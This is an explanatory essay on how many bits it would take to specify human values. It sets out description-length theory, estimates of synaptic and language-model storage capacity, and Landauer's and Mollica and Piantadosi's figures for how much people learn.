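# Storage capacity, learned information and the number of bits needed to specify human values

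## What is being counted when someone says human values fit in a few megabytes?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people would want them to. Part of the task is to get a system to judge outcomes and actions roughly as a person would, which raises the question of how much information it takes to specify what people value. Some writers on alignment have long held that the amount is large. Others reply that it can't be very large, because people learn their values while growing up and can take in only a limited amount of information in that time. For instance, one estimate puts what an adult has learned of their native language at about 1.5 megabytes, less than many phone photos.

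At its strongest, the argument has four steps:

1. Experience teaches a person a limited number of bits over a lifetime, and for some kinds of knowledge the total is only megabytes.
2. A person's values are among the things that experience teaches. The same child, raised elsewhere, would have grown up to care about somewhat different things.
3. A part can't be larger than the whole, so the values take no more bits than all the learning did.
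4. Therefore nobody needs to hand an AI system more than that many bits to give it the same values.

The conclusion matters because it seems to threaten the thesis of Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment. The entry holds that anyone who wrote an AI to do the right things, without letting it learn anything further from humans, would have to put a large amount of data into its preferences. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on alignment, compared the hope of compressing human morality into a simple utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) to the hope of compressing a large computer file to 10 bits. If the thesis is right, programmers can't write the goal by hand and must rely on methods by which a system learns it. If a few megabytes were enough, giving a system the goal would start to look as simple as sending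 it a file.

The two positions are less opposed than they look. Arbital calls human values complex in the sense that they won't fit in one page of Python code, and its illustrations use an imaginary specification of worthwhile happiness that is 1,000 bytes long, a thousandth of a megabyte. A specification can easily be too long for a programmer to write out correctly and still fit on a memory stick. People sometimes infer from the thesis that human values are too complex to convey to a machine by any route, and the four steps would mainly weaken that stronger claim.

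### Bits and shortest descriptions

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Eight bits make a byte, so a megabyte is 8 million bits. Claude Shannon built information theory on this unit in 1948, using it to measure what a sender must transmit so that a receiver can tell which of a set of possible messages the sender chose. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that a source that can send only two messages conveys at most 1 bit each time, however long and intricate those messages are. For example, if two friends each own *Middlemarch* and *War and Peace* and have agreed on a signal for each book, one can tell the other which novel is meant with a single bit. The receiver can then read the novel only because she already has a copy.

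In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure that applies to a single object and doesn't depend on a set of alternatives. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then halts. The first million digits of π have a very small K(x), because a short program can compute them. A million rolls of a fair ten-sided die take up the same space on a disk, but almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of rolls. "Description length" is a looser term for the same idea. It means the length of the shortest message or program that picks out a thing, to a stated precision, for a given reader, which is whatever decodes the message, such as a person, a program or an AI system.

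How long a description needs to be depends on what its reader already has. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines the conditional complexity K(x|y) as the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input "for free". K(x|y) is never more than K(x) plus a small constant, and it can be far less. If y already contains a copy of x, for example, the program can be very short.

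Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes K(x) by at most the length of a translator between them, which doesn't depend on x. This difference becomes negligible as strings get longer, but it may still matter for a single fixed object, and Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a bare statement of the form K(a) = b "is not very meaningful". A figure in megabytes for human values has the same problem until someone specifies what will decode the description.

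No program can compute K(x) in general, either. The length of any description that works is an upper bound, but failing to find a short description never proves that none exists. Arbital instead uses a counting argument to expect that attempts to reduce values to one elegant principle will fail. There are few short programs, so fewer than 1 in 2^k strings of a given length can be compressed by more than k bits, and most 1,000-byte strings can't be shortened much. This argument is weak by itself, because human values aren't a randomly chosen string. They come from evolution and learning, and a commenter on the online essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* notes that effective learning algorithms, including the brain's, need a strong bias towards simplicity to work at all.

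K(x) also ignores running time, which makes a great difference for values. Arbital describes a hypothetical Turing machine (an idealised computer) with only 100 states that picks out human value by re-running whole evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. The machine would be a very short description of human value, but nobody could or should run it. Arbital therefore limits its thesis to AI development methods that are workable and acceptable in the real world. Any useful figure for the size of human values needs a similar limit on what the reader of the description can compute.

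### What a prior saves

A prior is the probability a reader gives each possibility before seeing any evidence. With the best code for that prior, naming a possibility of probability p takes log2(1/p) bits, rounded up to a whole number. A possibility with a chance of one in two takes 1 bit, one in 1,024 takes 10 bits, and one in a million takes about 20.

English text shows how much a better prior can reduce the number of bits needed. Baez (2022), in *Information*, gives the figures. A reader who treats about 32 letters as equally likely needs 5 bits for each one. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to about 4.1 bits. In 1948 Shannon estimated 2.3 bits by accounting for correlations within blocks of eight letters, and two years later he estimated about 1 bit using blocks of a hundred letters. Better expectations therefore reduce the bits needed for the same text by four fifths.

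The rule also gives a measure of learning. Acquired information is the number of bits by which experience narrows down what a learner knows or does, counted from where the learner started. A child who starts with 1,024 equally likely guesses about a new word's meaning and settles on the right one has acquired 10 bits. Another child, who gave the right meaning a one-in-four chance at the start, has acquired only 2. Both now know the word equally well, so nobody could tell from what they know now which of them learned more.

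### Descriptions that are good enough

Nobody needs a machine to reproduce every preference a person has, down to which of two mugs they reach for in the morning. Description length has a lossy version for such cases, in which the message only has to get close. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give one that suits machine learning. For them a task T consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule for scoring an output against its input. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program P whose average score is at least δ:

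C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional form, C(T_δ | θ), lets the program use the weights θ of a trained model (the numbers set by training) without counting them toward its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use school arithmetic as their running example. A program that solves 90% of word problems from scratch is presumably very long, because it has to handle ordinary language, plan a solution and do the sums. A program that can use a language model may be much shorter. They define the information the model contains about the task as the difference between the two lengths.

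For values, the inputs would be situations, the outputs would be verdicts, and the score would measure agreement with a person or with people in general. A program that reaches the required score is a value specification, a description that lets a given reader judge as people would, to a stated precision. Its length depends on the required score and the range of situations. A program needs far fewer bits to agree with someone nine times in ten about household chores than to agree 999 times in a thousand about circumstances no human has yet faced. A figure in megabytes is therefore incomplete without a score and a range of situations.

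### A song on a phone

A phone with 64 gigabytes of storage might hold only one song, in a 3-megabyte file. Its storage capacity is the most it could hold, 64 gigabytes or 512 billion bits, and would be the same if the phone were empty. Baez applies the same distinction between capacity and information to newspapers. A year of the *New York Times* contains far less information than all its newsprint could hold, because the paper prints thousands of identical copies of each issue.

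The phone came without the song, so it acquired 3 megabytes, or 24 million bits, of information when the file was downloaded. Downloading the same file again would use more capacity but add no new information.

Now the owner wants a friend to hear the song, and the friend has a library of a million songs, numbered in an order they both know. If each song is equally likely, identifying the right one takes log2(1,000,000) bits, which is a little under 20, so the owner can send a 20-bit number. That length is the song's conditional description length given the library, and it is more than a million times smaller than the file. The number can be this short because the friend already has the library, which takes up 3 terabytes, nearly fifty times what the phone could hold. A listener without the library would need the full 3 megabytes.

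Even the 3-megabyte figure depends on how much precision is kept and what software the listener already has. Three minutes of stereo sound takes about 32 megabytes on a compact disc, and the smaller file leaves out detail that most people don't miss. The figure also excludes the software needed to decode the file.

### Where the argument changes quantity

A child resembles the friend more than the phone. The phone has to acquire the whole file because it starts with no music, while the friend needs only the 20 bits that identify the song because the library supplies the rest. Newborn humans also start with a lot in place, and normal development adds more that nearly everyone shares: drives, ways of perceiving, and inductive biases, which are whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Together these make up a human-like prior, and the bits a person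 learns are in addition to it.

Let v be a person's values, h the human starting point, and a whatever an AI system starts with. On a charitable reading, the first three steps of the argument put a ceiling on K(v|h), the number of bits needed to pick out the values for a reader who starts where a human does. The fourth step needs a ceiling on K(v|a), but a plays no part in the earlier steps. Step 4 therefore relies on an unstated switch from h to a, as if the phone's owner had sent the 20-bit number to a stranger. The number of extra bits the AI system needs depends on how much of h it already has.

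The closest published relative of the argument, the LessWrong post *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, shows how easily an estimate can change what it takes as given. It begins with an unconditional bound. The human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed people, and some basic biochemistry come to around 10 gigabytes, from which a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate humans and study what they value. Because this would take an astonishing amount of computation, the post turns to what a mildly superhuman system could actually use. A generous reference library, with a hundred thousand-page volumes on each of a hundred subjects, would take 100 gigabytes to a terabyte. At the low end, the post estimates what good zookeepers or parents have learned at around 100 megabytes. Parents, however, can use their own human reactions to guess how a child feels. To make up for an AI system's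 lack of these reactions, the post gives it a future language model and leaves the model's size out of the count, on the ground that people will build one anyway.

The post estimates 10^8 to 10^12 bytes and remarks that human values would fit on a USB stick. Even the low end, 100 megabytes, is well above a few megabytes. The post acknowledges the language model and says that its real question concerns a system that already has such resources, but its title and headline figure omit this condition. One commenter proposes the term "relative complexity" for the length of a description given to a reader who already has a copy of the internet or similar records of life on Earth. The commenter considers this measure much lower and more relevant.

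A similar swap can happen with concepts inside a model. In the discussion under *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, one commenter cites experiments in which one or a few directions in a language model's internal activity control how well or badly it behaves across many topics, and suggests that values must therefore be low-dimensional. Another replies that such a direction relies on the model's existing understanding of goodness rather than describing goodness itself. The model probably has a direction for "elephant" too, but one couldn't explain elephants to an alien with a single 16-bit number. The first commenter largely accepts this and offers a different bound. A model with 8 billion weights, at one byte each, contains a decent approximation of human goodness along with everything else it has learned, so the approximation takes at most 8 gigabytes. That bound doesn't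 assume a reader who already understands people, and it is thousands of times larger than the megabyte figures, though the true length could be far below it.

### Whose values, and which part of them

"Human values" can mean at least three things, each needing a description of a different length. One is the values of a single person, including their loyalties, tastes and convictions. Describing these from scratch may take a long text, but a reader who already has a good account of people in general needs only the differences, which may be few. This saving applies only from the second person onwards.

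"Human values" can also mean the values people have in common. Leaving out individual quirks could make this specification shorter than a full account of any one person's values, but describing the range of disagreement between people would make it longer again. Arbital quotes the philosopher William Frankena's attempt at the common part, a list of things that many cultures value for their own sake: life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a dozen or so more. The list takes up about 600 bytes as plain text. An English-speaking adult gets a fair outline of human concerns from it because they already have the concepts the words refer to. Arbital's claim of complexity is about those concepts. It argues that many of the terms have no simple definition that would separate the valuable forms of a thing from the worthless ones.

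Finally, some people mean the inborn drives from which values develop. These may well have the shortest description of the three. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who speaks of thousands of lines of pseudocode in the brain's "steering system", the part that generates basic motivations. At forty characters a line, five thousand lines would come to 200 kilobytes. A commenter there objects that this puts no useful limit on how long a description of a person's eventual values must be, because those values also depend on all of the person's experience, which takes far longer to describe. Another commenter, on *the big picture of alignment talk part 1*, doubts that genes alone can be treated as the source of human values, and points to the gap between Stone Age values and modern ones. A description that starts with the drives therefore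 has to include the learning process and the person's experience as well, or else describe the resulting values directly.

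## How much could a brain store, and why does that say little about its values?

The brain has to keep some record of a person's values, however they were acquired, so its storage capacity seems to limit how much information those values can contain. The usual estimate of that capacity multiplies the number of synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another, by the number of bits each can store. A human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. They differ in strength, which is how much effect a signal has on the receiving cell, and learning changes these strengths. If each synapse can take 26 distinguishable strengths, it can store log2(26), or about 4.7 bits. The total is then 4.7 × 10^14 to 4.7 × 10^15 bits, or 59 to 590 terabytes. Even the low end is tens of millions of times the 1.5-megabyte estimate for a native language.

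### Where the 4.7 bits comes from

The figure comes from a study of rat brain tissue by Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming new memories. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre and contained 287 complete dendritic spines, the tiny knobs on a receiving cell where synapses sit. Stronger synapses have larger spine heads, so the volume of the head can be used to estimate the strength of the synapse.

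It is hard to tell which differences in synapse size carry information. Sometimes a single incoming fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of a receiving cell. Both have had the same history of signals, so if that history determines their size, they should match, and any mismatch shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. Bartol and colleagues based their estimate on 17 such pairs from three rats. In the median pair, the standard deviation of the two volumes was only 8.3% of their mean. Synapses that shared a fibre but sat on different branches matched no better than random pairs.

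The largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. To count the sizes that fit into this range, Bartol and colleagues spaced them so that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. With 8.3% variation, each size has to be about 17% larger than the one below it:

N = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

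The factor 1.015 comes from the 69% threshold. Raising the threshold to 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. The number of bits hardly changes because doubling the number of sizes adds only one bit.

Later measurements have mostly been lower. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalyzed the same block of tissue by sorting the spine heads into non-overlapping bins. They found 24 sizes, and 4.1 bits after accounting for how common each size was. They also showed that the older method is sensitive to outliers. Adding one unusually large spine from an earlier study would raise the older method's count to 39 sizes, but the new method's only to 25.

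Estimates differ for other parts of the brain. Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, applied the original method to another region of the rat hippocampus and got 2.7 bits per synapse. Thirty minutes after electrical stimulation that strengthens synapses, the figure was 3.7 bits. The 2.7 bits is hard to interpret because, in the unstimulated tissue, pairs of synapses with a shared history matched in size no better than random pairs (the median variation was 46% for both), so there was little sign that experience had set the sizes. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, pooled published measurements from many mammals, including humans. They estimated 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine and a capacity of about 125 to 190 gigabytes per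 cubic centimetre of cortex.

A study of mouse visual cortex suggests that the learned part could be smaller still. In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) measured 1,960 synapses between cells of a single type. The sizes fitted a model in which each synapse is either "small" or "large", with continuous variation added. Two synapses joining the same pair of cells tended to be both small or both large, but their continuous parts were unrelated. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that the continuous part may be mostly spontaneous fluctuation. If so, experience controls at most one bit at such a synapse, however precisely its size can be measured. The two-state pattern disappeared when they included a broader range of cortical synapses, so it may not hold for the brain as a whole.

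At one bit per synapse, the total would be 12.5 to 125 terabytes. The disagreement over bits per synapse therefore matters less than the tenfold uncertainty about the number of synapses. Under any of these estimates, the total is far larger than a few megabytes.

### How much detail to count

The calculation so far counts only the strengths of synapses. It leaves out which cells are connected, which learning can also change as spines appear and disappear. Identifying one cell out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, nearly eight times as many as recording a synapse's strength, though a real synapse has far fewer cells within reach, so it would need fewer bits. The calculation also leaves out the chemical state of each cell. For such reasons, Samavat and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound on what synapses can store.

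The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that has since closed, estimated how much storage a software copy of a human brain would need in its *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (2008). The answer depends almost entirely on the level of detail:

| Level of detail | What the copy records | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Brain regions | 10^5 regions and 10^7 connections | 30 megabytes |
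| Groups of cells | 10^8 groups and 10^13 connections | 50 terabytes |
| Individual cells | 10^11 cells and 10^15 connections | 8,000 terabytes |
| Electrical state | 10 variables in each of 10^15 compartments | 10,000 terabytes |
| Proteins and other chemicals | 1,000 substances in each of 10^16 compartments | 10 million terabytes |
| Individual molecules | 10^25 molecules | 310 trillion terabytes |

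The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 10^19. The institute presents these as order-of-magnitude estimates and calls them "quite debatable", but no plausible correction would remove a gap of that size. Even a map limited to synapses requires a similar choice about how much detail to record. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) estimates storage separately for a map that records only which cells connect, one that adds each synapse's location, and one that adds its size.

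A more detailed copy doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of how much someone knows. In the molecular copy, 28 of the 31 bytes for each molecule give its position and velocity, which change constantly and preserve nothing the person has learned. The 30-megabyte copy, by contrast, almost certainly leaves out most of what distinguishes one person from another. To choose a level of detail between them, we would need to know which physical differences affect what a brain does, and we can't learn that by counting its parts.

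### Why the contents can be much smaller than the store

Even if the synapse figure is right, a store that has to survive damage can't fill all of its capacity with separate facts. If a system keeps three copies of each bit and goes by the majority, it can safely lose any one copy, but it uses three bits of capacity to hold one bit of information. The brain loses parts all the time. Karbowski and Urban note that small spines can vanish within days, while large ones can last for months or years. They favour the view that long-term memory lies in the pattern across a large population of synapses, so that losing a single connection doesn't matter.

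The brain must also be able to retrieve the information it stores. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes what an ideal observer could read by inspecting every synapse from what a network can store and safely retrieve through its own signals. A synapse responds to only some of the signals that reach it, so one signal reveals little about its strength. Bartol and colleagues calculate that averaging out this randomness to within 8.3% takes 145 signals at a synapse that responds half the time, and 1,306 at one that responds a tenth of the time.

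Theorists therefore measure memory capacity by what a network can recall. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2014) analyses networks in which a stored memory is a pattern of activity that keeps itself going once the network reaches it. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) studies synapses with a limited number of strengths, where new memories overwrite old ones. With about as many synapses per cell as real brains have, these networks stored roughly as much as networks whose synapses could take any strength, so more distinguishable strengths per synapse don't necessarily add usable memory.

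Many different physical states also produce the same behaviour. In a simple artificial network, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged. Recording the order of the units in a layer of 1,000 takes about 8,500 bits, none of which affects what the network does. Brains aren't built in such tidy layers, but many small changes to a brain's synapses presumably make no difference to any judgement the person would make.

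These measures reveal little about learning. Karbowski and Urban compared spines from the hippocampus of people aged from 2 to 71 and found nearly the same distribution of lengths and head diameters at all ages, and so nearly the same number of bits per spine, although a 71-year-old has learned far more than a toddler. They also found that spine volumes in the cortex are almost as random as their average size allows. That means a high information capacity, but a store full of random numbers would score just as well. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that a person's memory holds about a billion bits of learned information, at least a hundred thousand times less than the synapse totals.

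### Filling a language model until it is full

Researchers can fill a language model, a program trained to predict text, with data of a known size until it can store no more, but nobody can do this with a brain. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, or weights, on random sequences of 64 tokens, the units in which such models process text. Each token was chosen independently from 2,048 equally likely ones, so it carried 11 bits and a full sequence carried 704. Random data has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing something about the particular sequences it has seen.

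Morris and colleagues calculated how many bits it would take to encode the whole dataset using the trained model's predictions, and subtracted this from the dataset's known size. The difference is the amount the model has memorised. Models memorised small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, equivalent to roughly 36,000 of the random sequences.

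These models normally used 16 bits of computer memory for each parameter. Doubling that to 32 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so nearly all of the extra memory added nothing to capacity. Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data. A model with 8 billion parameters is 400 times larger than the largest in this experiment. If the same rate holds at that size, its capacity is about 3.6 gigabytes, less than half the 8-gigabyte ceiling that comes from allowing one byte per weight.

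Real text is harder to analyse because a model can predict it well by memorising it or by generalising. For example, a model that correctly gives 2 to the power of 100 may have memorised the answer or worked it out. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues used a reference model with much broader training to estimate how predictable a text is from general patterns. If a passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 60 with the model under study, the model under study has memorised 40 bits of detail about it. If both models need 60 bits, the measure counts no memorised detail.

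When the training set was small, the models stored details of individual passages. Once it outgrew their capacity, they memorised less about each passage and began to predict new text better. With enough training text, they could complete passages they had trained on only about as often as passages they had never seen, which means that general patterns accounted for their successes. They were using the same capacity to store different things. This distinction also matters for values, because someone could memorise the right verdict on a thousand moral cases and have no idea what to do about the next one, or use the same amount of memory for concepts that apply to all of them.

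In a more recent experiment, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) used the same basic method and found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. Their models had a different design, with only two layers and a single attention head, the component that combines information from different positions in the input. They also used a different task, in which each example was a four-token input with one random label. They counted only the bits in the label, fewer than 8 in their main experiments, while Morris and colleagues counted information in all 64 tokens of a sequence. Song and Ye's models presumably also used some of their parameters to recognise each input, which a count of label bits leaves out. Because the experiments differed in so many ways, the gap doesn't show that either measurement is wrong, but it does mean that no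 single number of bits per parameter applies to every network and task.

Song and Ye also found that models can generalise before they run out of capacity. They trained models on division in a number system that wraps round at a prime, like a clock with 113 hours, and showed them half of all the possible problems. When the prime is 113, memorising those answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, although a very short program can compute them all. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorise their training set, yet learned to solve unseen problems without memorising it first. Larger models memorised the training answers first and learned to solve new problems later. Song and Ye argue that the outcome depends on whether a model memorises or generalises faster, and that larger models memorise faster. So even researchers who know a network's exact capacity and training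 data can't tell from the capacity alone whether it has stored a table of answers or a rule.

### What a ceiling can rule out

A sufficiently detailed record of someone's brain, together with a program to run it, would specify that person's values, because one could describe a situation to the simulated person and ask for a verdict. The shortest description of those values, for a computer able to run the simulation, therefore can't be longer than the record and program combined. If a record of individual cells and their connections preserves the person's judgement, the upper limit is about 8,000 terabytes by the Future of Humanity Institute's estimate, plus the length of the program. So a person's values can't be infinitely complex, or need more storage than everything else in the person's head combined. The 59 to 590 terabytes estimated from synapse strengths aren't a strict upper limit,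 because Bartol and colleagues present their 4.7 bits as a lower bound on what a synapse can hold.

A limit of 8,000 terabytes is more than five billion times the 1.5-megabyte language estimate, so a person's values could take up a few megabytes or a thousand terabytes and still fit within it. The limit also doesn't show how few bits would be enough to specify those values to a system that already has most of what a human brain has. A small adapter, for example, can change the behaviour of a large language model. A count of synapses can't separate what a person learned from what they started with either, because a synapse can have the same strength whether genes, chance or experience set it.

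## How much do people take in from experience, and what do the estimates leave out?

It's easier to measure learning by testing people than by inspecting their brains. A psychologist can show people something new, test them on it later, and work out how many bits they must have kept to score as well as they did. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer used such results to estimate that a person retains about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime. Later researchers have estimated how much adults know about their native language and how fast people can act on information.

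### Two bits per second

Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes or days later, they took tests, often true-or-false or multiple-choice, on which even a vague memory helps. Because people can guess some answers, a second group often took the same test without having seen or heard the material. As Merkle (1988) describes in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer used the difference between the groups' scores to estimate how many bits the first group had remembered, then divided that by the time they had spent on the material. The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

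The online essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reproduces his main figures. People who read with concentration at 180 words a minute kept about 0.4 bits per word, or 1.2 bits per second. At Shannon's rate of about 1 bit per letter, a five-letter word carries about 5 bits, so they kept less than a tenth of the information in what they read.

For pictures the rate was 2.3 bits per second. Landauer imagined that the brain stores each picture as a random code, and he estimated the length of the codes from how often people mistake new pictures for ones they have seen. Shorter codes lead to more mistakes, because a new picture is more likely to match a stored code by chance. If someone has seen 1,000 pictures and the codes are 10 bits long, there are only 1,024 possible codes, so more than half of all new pictures would look familiar. With 14-bit codes, only about 6% would. Landauer's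 estimates fell between 10 and 14 bits per picture.

The estimate is much lower if the same memories have to carry a message. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* concludes that a person could store no more than a few kilobytes by using the familiarity of pictures to encode information. If people judge correctly 80% of the time whether they have seen a picture, each picture can carry at most 0.28 bits of a message. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The higher figure is the length of code that would explain how well people recognise pictures, and the lower one is how much someone could reliably write into that memory and read back.

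To get a lifetime total, Landauer multiplied his rates by 70 years, or about 1.5 billion waking seconds. The reading rate gives 1.8 billion bits and the picture rate 3.4 billion. He then allowed for forgetting one in every billion stored bits each second. With 2 bits coming in per second, memory would stop growing at 2 billion bits, because it would then lose 2 bits per second. After 70 years, the net gain would be 1.4 billion bits.

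Landauer also made a separate estimate from what adults know about words. He estimated the size of a network of word meanings, allowed for 15 domains of knowledge, and got half a billion bits. Lesk averages all five totals in *How Much Information Is There In the World?* and gets 227 megabytes. But the first four all depend on the same few measurements of learning rates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The word estimate is the only independent check, and it is within a factor of seven of the others, which is good agreement for such a rough calculation.

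Landauer's method assumes that people learn throughout their waking lives at the rate they reach in an experiment. People presumably learn faster during concentrated reading than while washing up, so this could make the total too high. On the other hand, practice can raise the rate. *One Minute Every Moment*, an online essay on working memory, cites Andrea Muzii, who memorised a 630-digit number within five minutes. That is about 2,000 bits, or nearly 7 bits per second, although he didn't have to retain the number long term.

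Hunter criticised Landauer's estimate two years later in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Landauer called his reply *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. He was estimating how much information people had acquired, not how much they could store. His original paper had already suggested that the brain has far more capacity than a billion bits, and that it may use the excess to find memories by their content and to survive damage. Merkle nevertheless presents the billion bits as a measurement of human memory capacity, and readers who know the figure only from such accounts could easily mistake it for a limit on what a brain can hold.

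The experiments also left out several kinds of learning. Merkle points out that Landauer didn't measure how many bits per second people acquire when they learn to ride a bicycle. The comparison between groups leaves out even more, because a question that both groups answer equally well adds nothing to the total, even if the answer draws on years of experience. This excludes whatever the groups had in common, including the years everyone had already spent learning to see, listen and read. So two bits per second is the rate at which people add to what they have already learned. Landauer's totals apply that rate from birth, when a child has much less to build on.

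### What an adult knows about a language

The 1.5-megabyte estimate for a native language comes from Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. They didn't measure learning as it happens. Instead, they estimated how uncertain a child is about some part of the language before learning it, and subtracted the uncertainty that an adult still has. If R is the thing to be learned, D is the child's experience, and H is uncertainty in bits, the information acquired is:

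ΔH = H[R] − H[R | D]

They applied this to five parts of English:

| What the adult has learned | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| The sounds that make up each word | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
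| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The totals range from about 0.1 to 5.1 megabytes, with a best guess of 1.56, or about 1,900 bits a day over 18 years. Mollica and Piantadosi present these as order-of-magnitude estimates.

The estimate for speech sounds is the simplest. English speakers tell "p" from "b" partly by the delay before the voice starts. Mollica and Piantadosi assume that a child begins by treating every delay within a 400-millisecond range as equally likely, and that an adult expects a narrow band for each sound. Narrowing the range to an eighth of its width would take 3 bits of information. They allow 15 bits for each of 50 sounds, or 750 bits in total.

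To estimate how much information people store about how words sound, Mollica and Piantadosi measured how predictable each word in a large lexicon is from the sound patterns of English. A model based only on how common each sound is needed 43 bits per word, and one based on sequences of four sounds needed 16. They guessed that better models would bring this down to 10, and multiplied by 40,000 words. But they had trained the models on the same lexicon, so the four-sound model was predicting words that were in its training data. They also left out the size of the model because they expected it to be much smaller than the lexicon, though a child has to learn those sound patterns too. Landauer estimated 30 to 50 bits for the sounds of a word. Using the 43-bit figure instead of 10 would add about 1.3 million bits, or 0.16 megabytes, to the total.

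For word frequency, 251 people each saw 190 pairs of words and chose the more common word in each pair. They were right 76.6% of the time. Mollica and Piantadosi take this to mean that people sort words into about four levels of frequency, which takes 2 bits per word. Their calculation assumes that people always choose wrongly when both words are in the same level. If people instead guess then, and are right half the time, the same score implies about two levels, or 1 bit, which matches the lower bound in the table.

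Mollica and Piantadosi estimate so few bits for syntax because they count only the information needed to group the words in each sentence correctly. A three-word sentence can group its words in two ways, as in "Bill [met John]" and "[Jill's sister] cried", so identifying the right grouping takes 1 bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings and takes 14 bits. They added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main constructions of English, and got 697. The calculation assumes that the learner already knows that sentences divide into nested pairs of parts, and only has to find out which parts go together.

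The list also leaves out much of what speakers know. Mollica and Piantadosi mention intonation, accents, the habits of individual speakers, which words tend to follow which, and pragmatics (how people understand more than a sentence's literal meaning). They didn't estimate these, either because nobody has described the possibilities precisely enough to count them or because doing so would count the same knowledge twice. The total also excludes facts about the world and skills such as playing the accordion, though it includes the meaning of the word "accordion".

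### Taking the word-meaning estimate apart

Word meanings account for 12 million of the 12.5 million bits. Mollica and Piantadosi picture every possible meaning as a point in a space, where similar meanings lie close together. A child who hears "accordion" for the first time doesn't know where in the space it belongs. An adult knows it belongs in a small region, but may be unsure whether that region includes concertinas. The information learned depends on how much smaller the adult's region is than the whole space.

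If the space has N dimensions, R is the spread of all meanings and r is the spread of one word's meaning, their formula is:

bits per word = (N / 2) × log2(R / r)

They estimated R and r from WordNet, a database of how English words are related in meaning. For each of 10,000 random nouns, they used the distance to a close neighbour as r and the distance to a typical or distant word as R. Most results were between half a bit and 2 bits per dimension. They settled on 1 bit, equivalent to one yes-or-no question about the word, which corresponds to an R four times as large as r.

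The number of dimensions comes from somewhere else. Landauer and Dumais, in *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (1997), had built a computer model that learned word meanings from the contexts in which words appear in text. Mollica and Piantadosi took their figure of 300 dimensions from that work, and give a range of 100 to 500 for studies of this kind. Their best guess is therefore:

40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit = 12,000,000 bits

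Each of these three numbers could reasonably be different. With 100 dimensions and half a bit for each, word meanings would take 2 million bits, or 250 kilobytes. With 500 dimensions and 2 bits for each, they would take 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes. So the estimate could vary twentyfold even if the method is sound.

The number of words is the best supported of the three. *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) estimates from a large online experiment that an average 20-year-old American knows 42,000 dictionary words and 4,200 expressions whose meaning isn't clear from their parts. But these come from only 11,100 word families, which are groups of related words such as "happy", "unhappy" and "happiness". A child who knows "happy" doesn't need another 300 bits to understand "unhappy". Counting only one meaning per family would reduce the 12 million bits to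 3.3 million.

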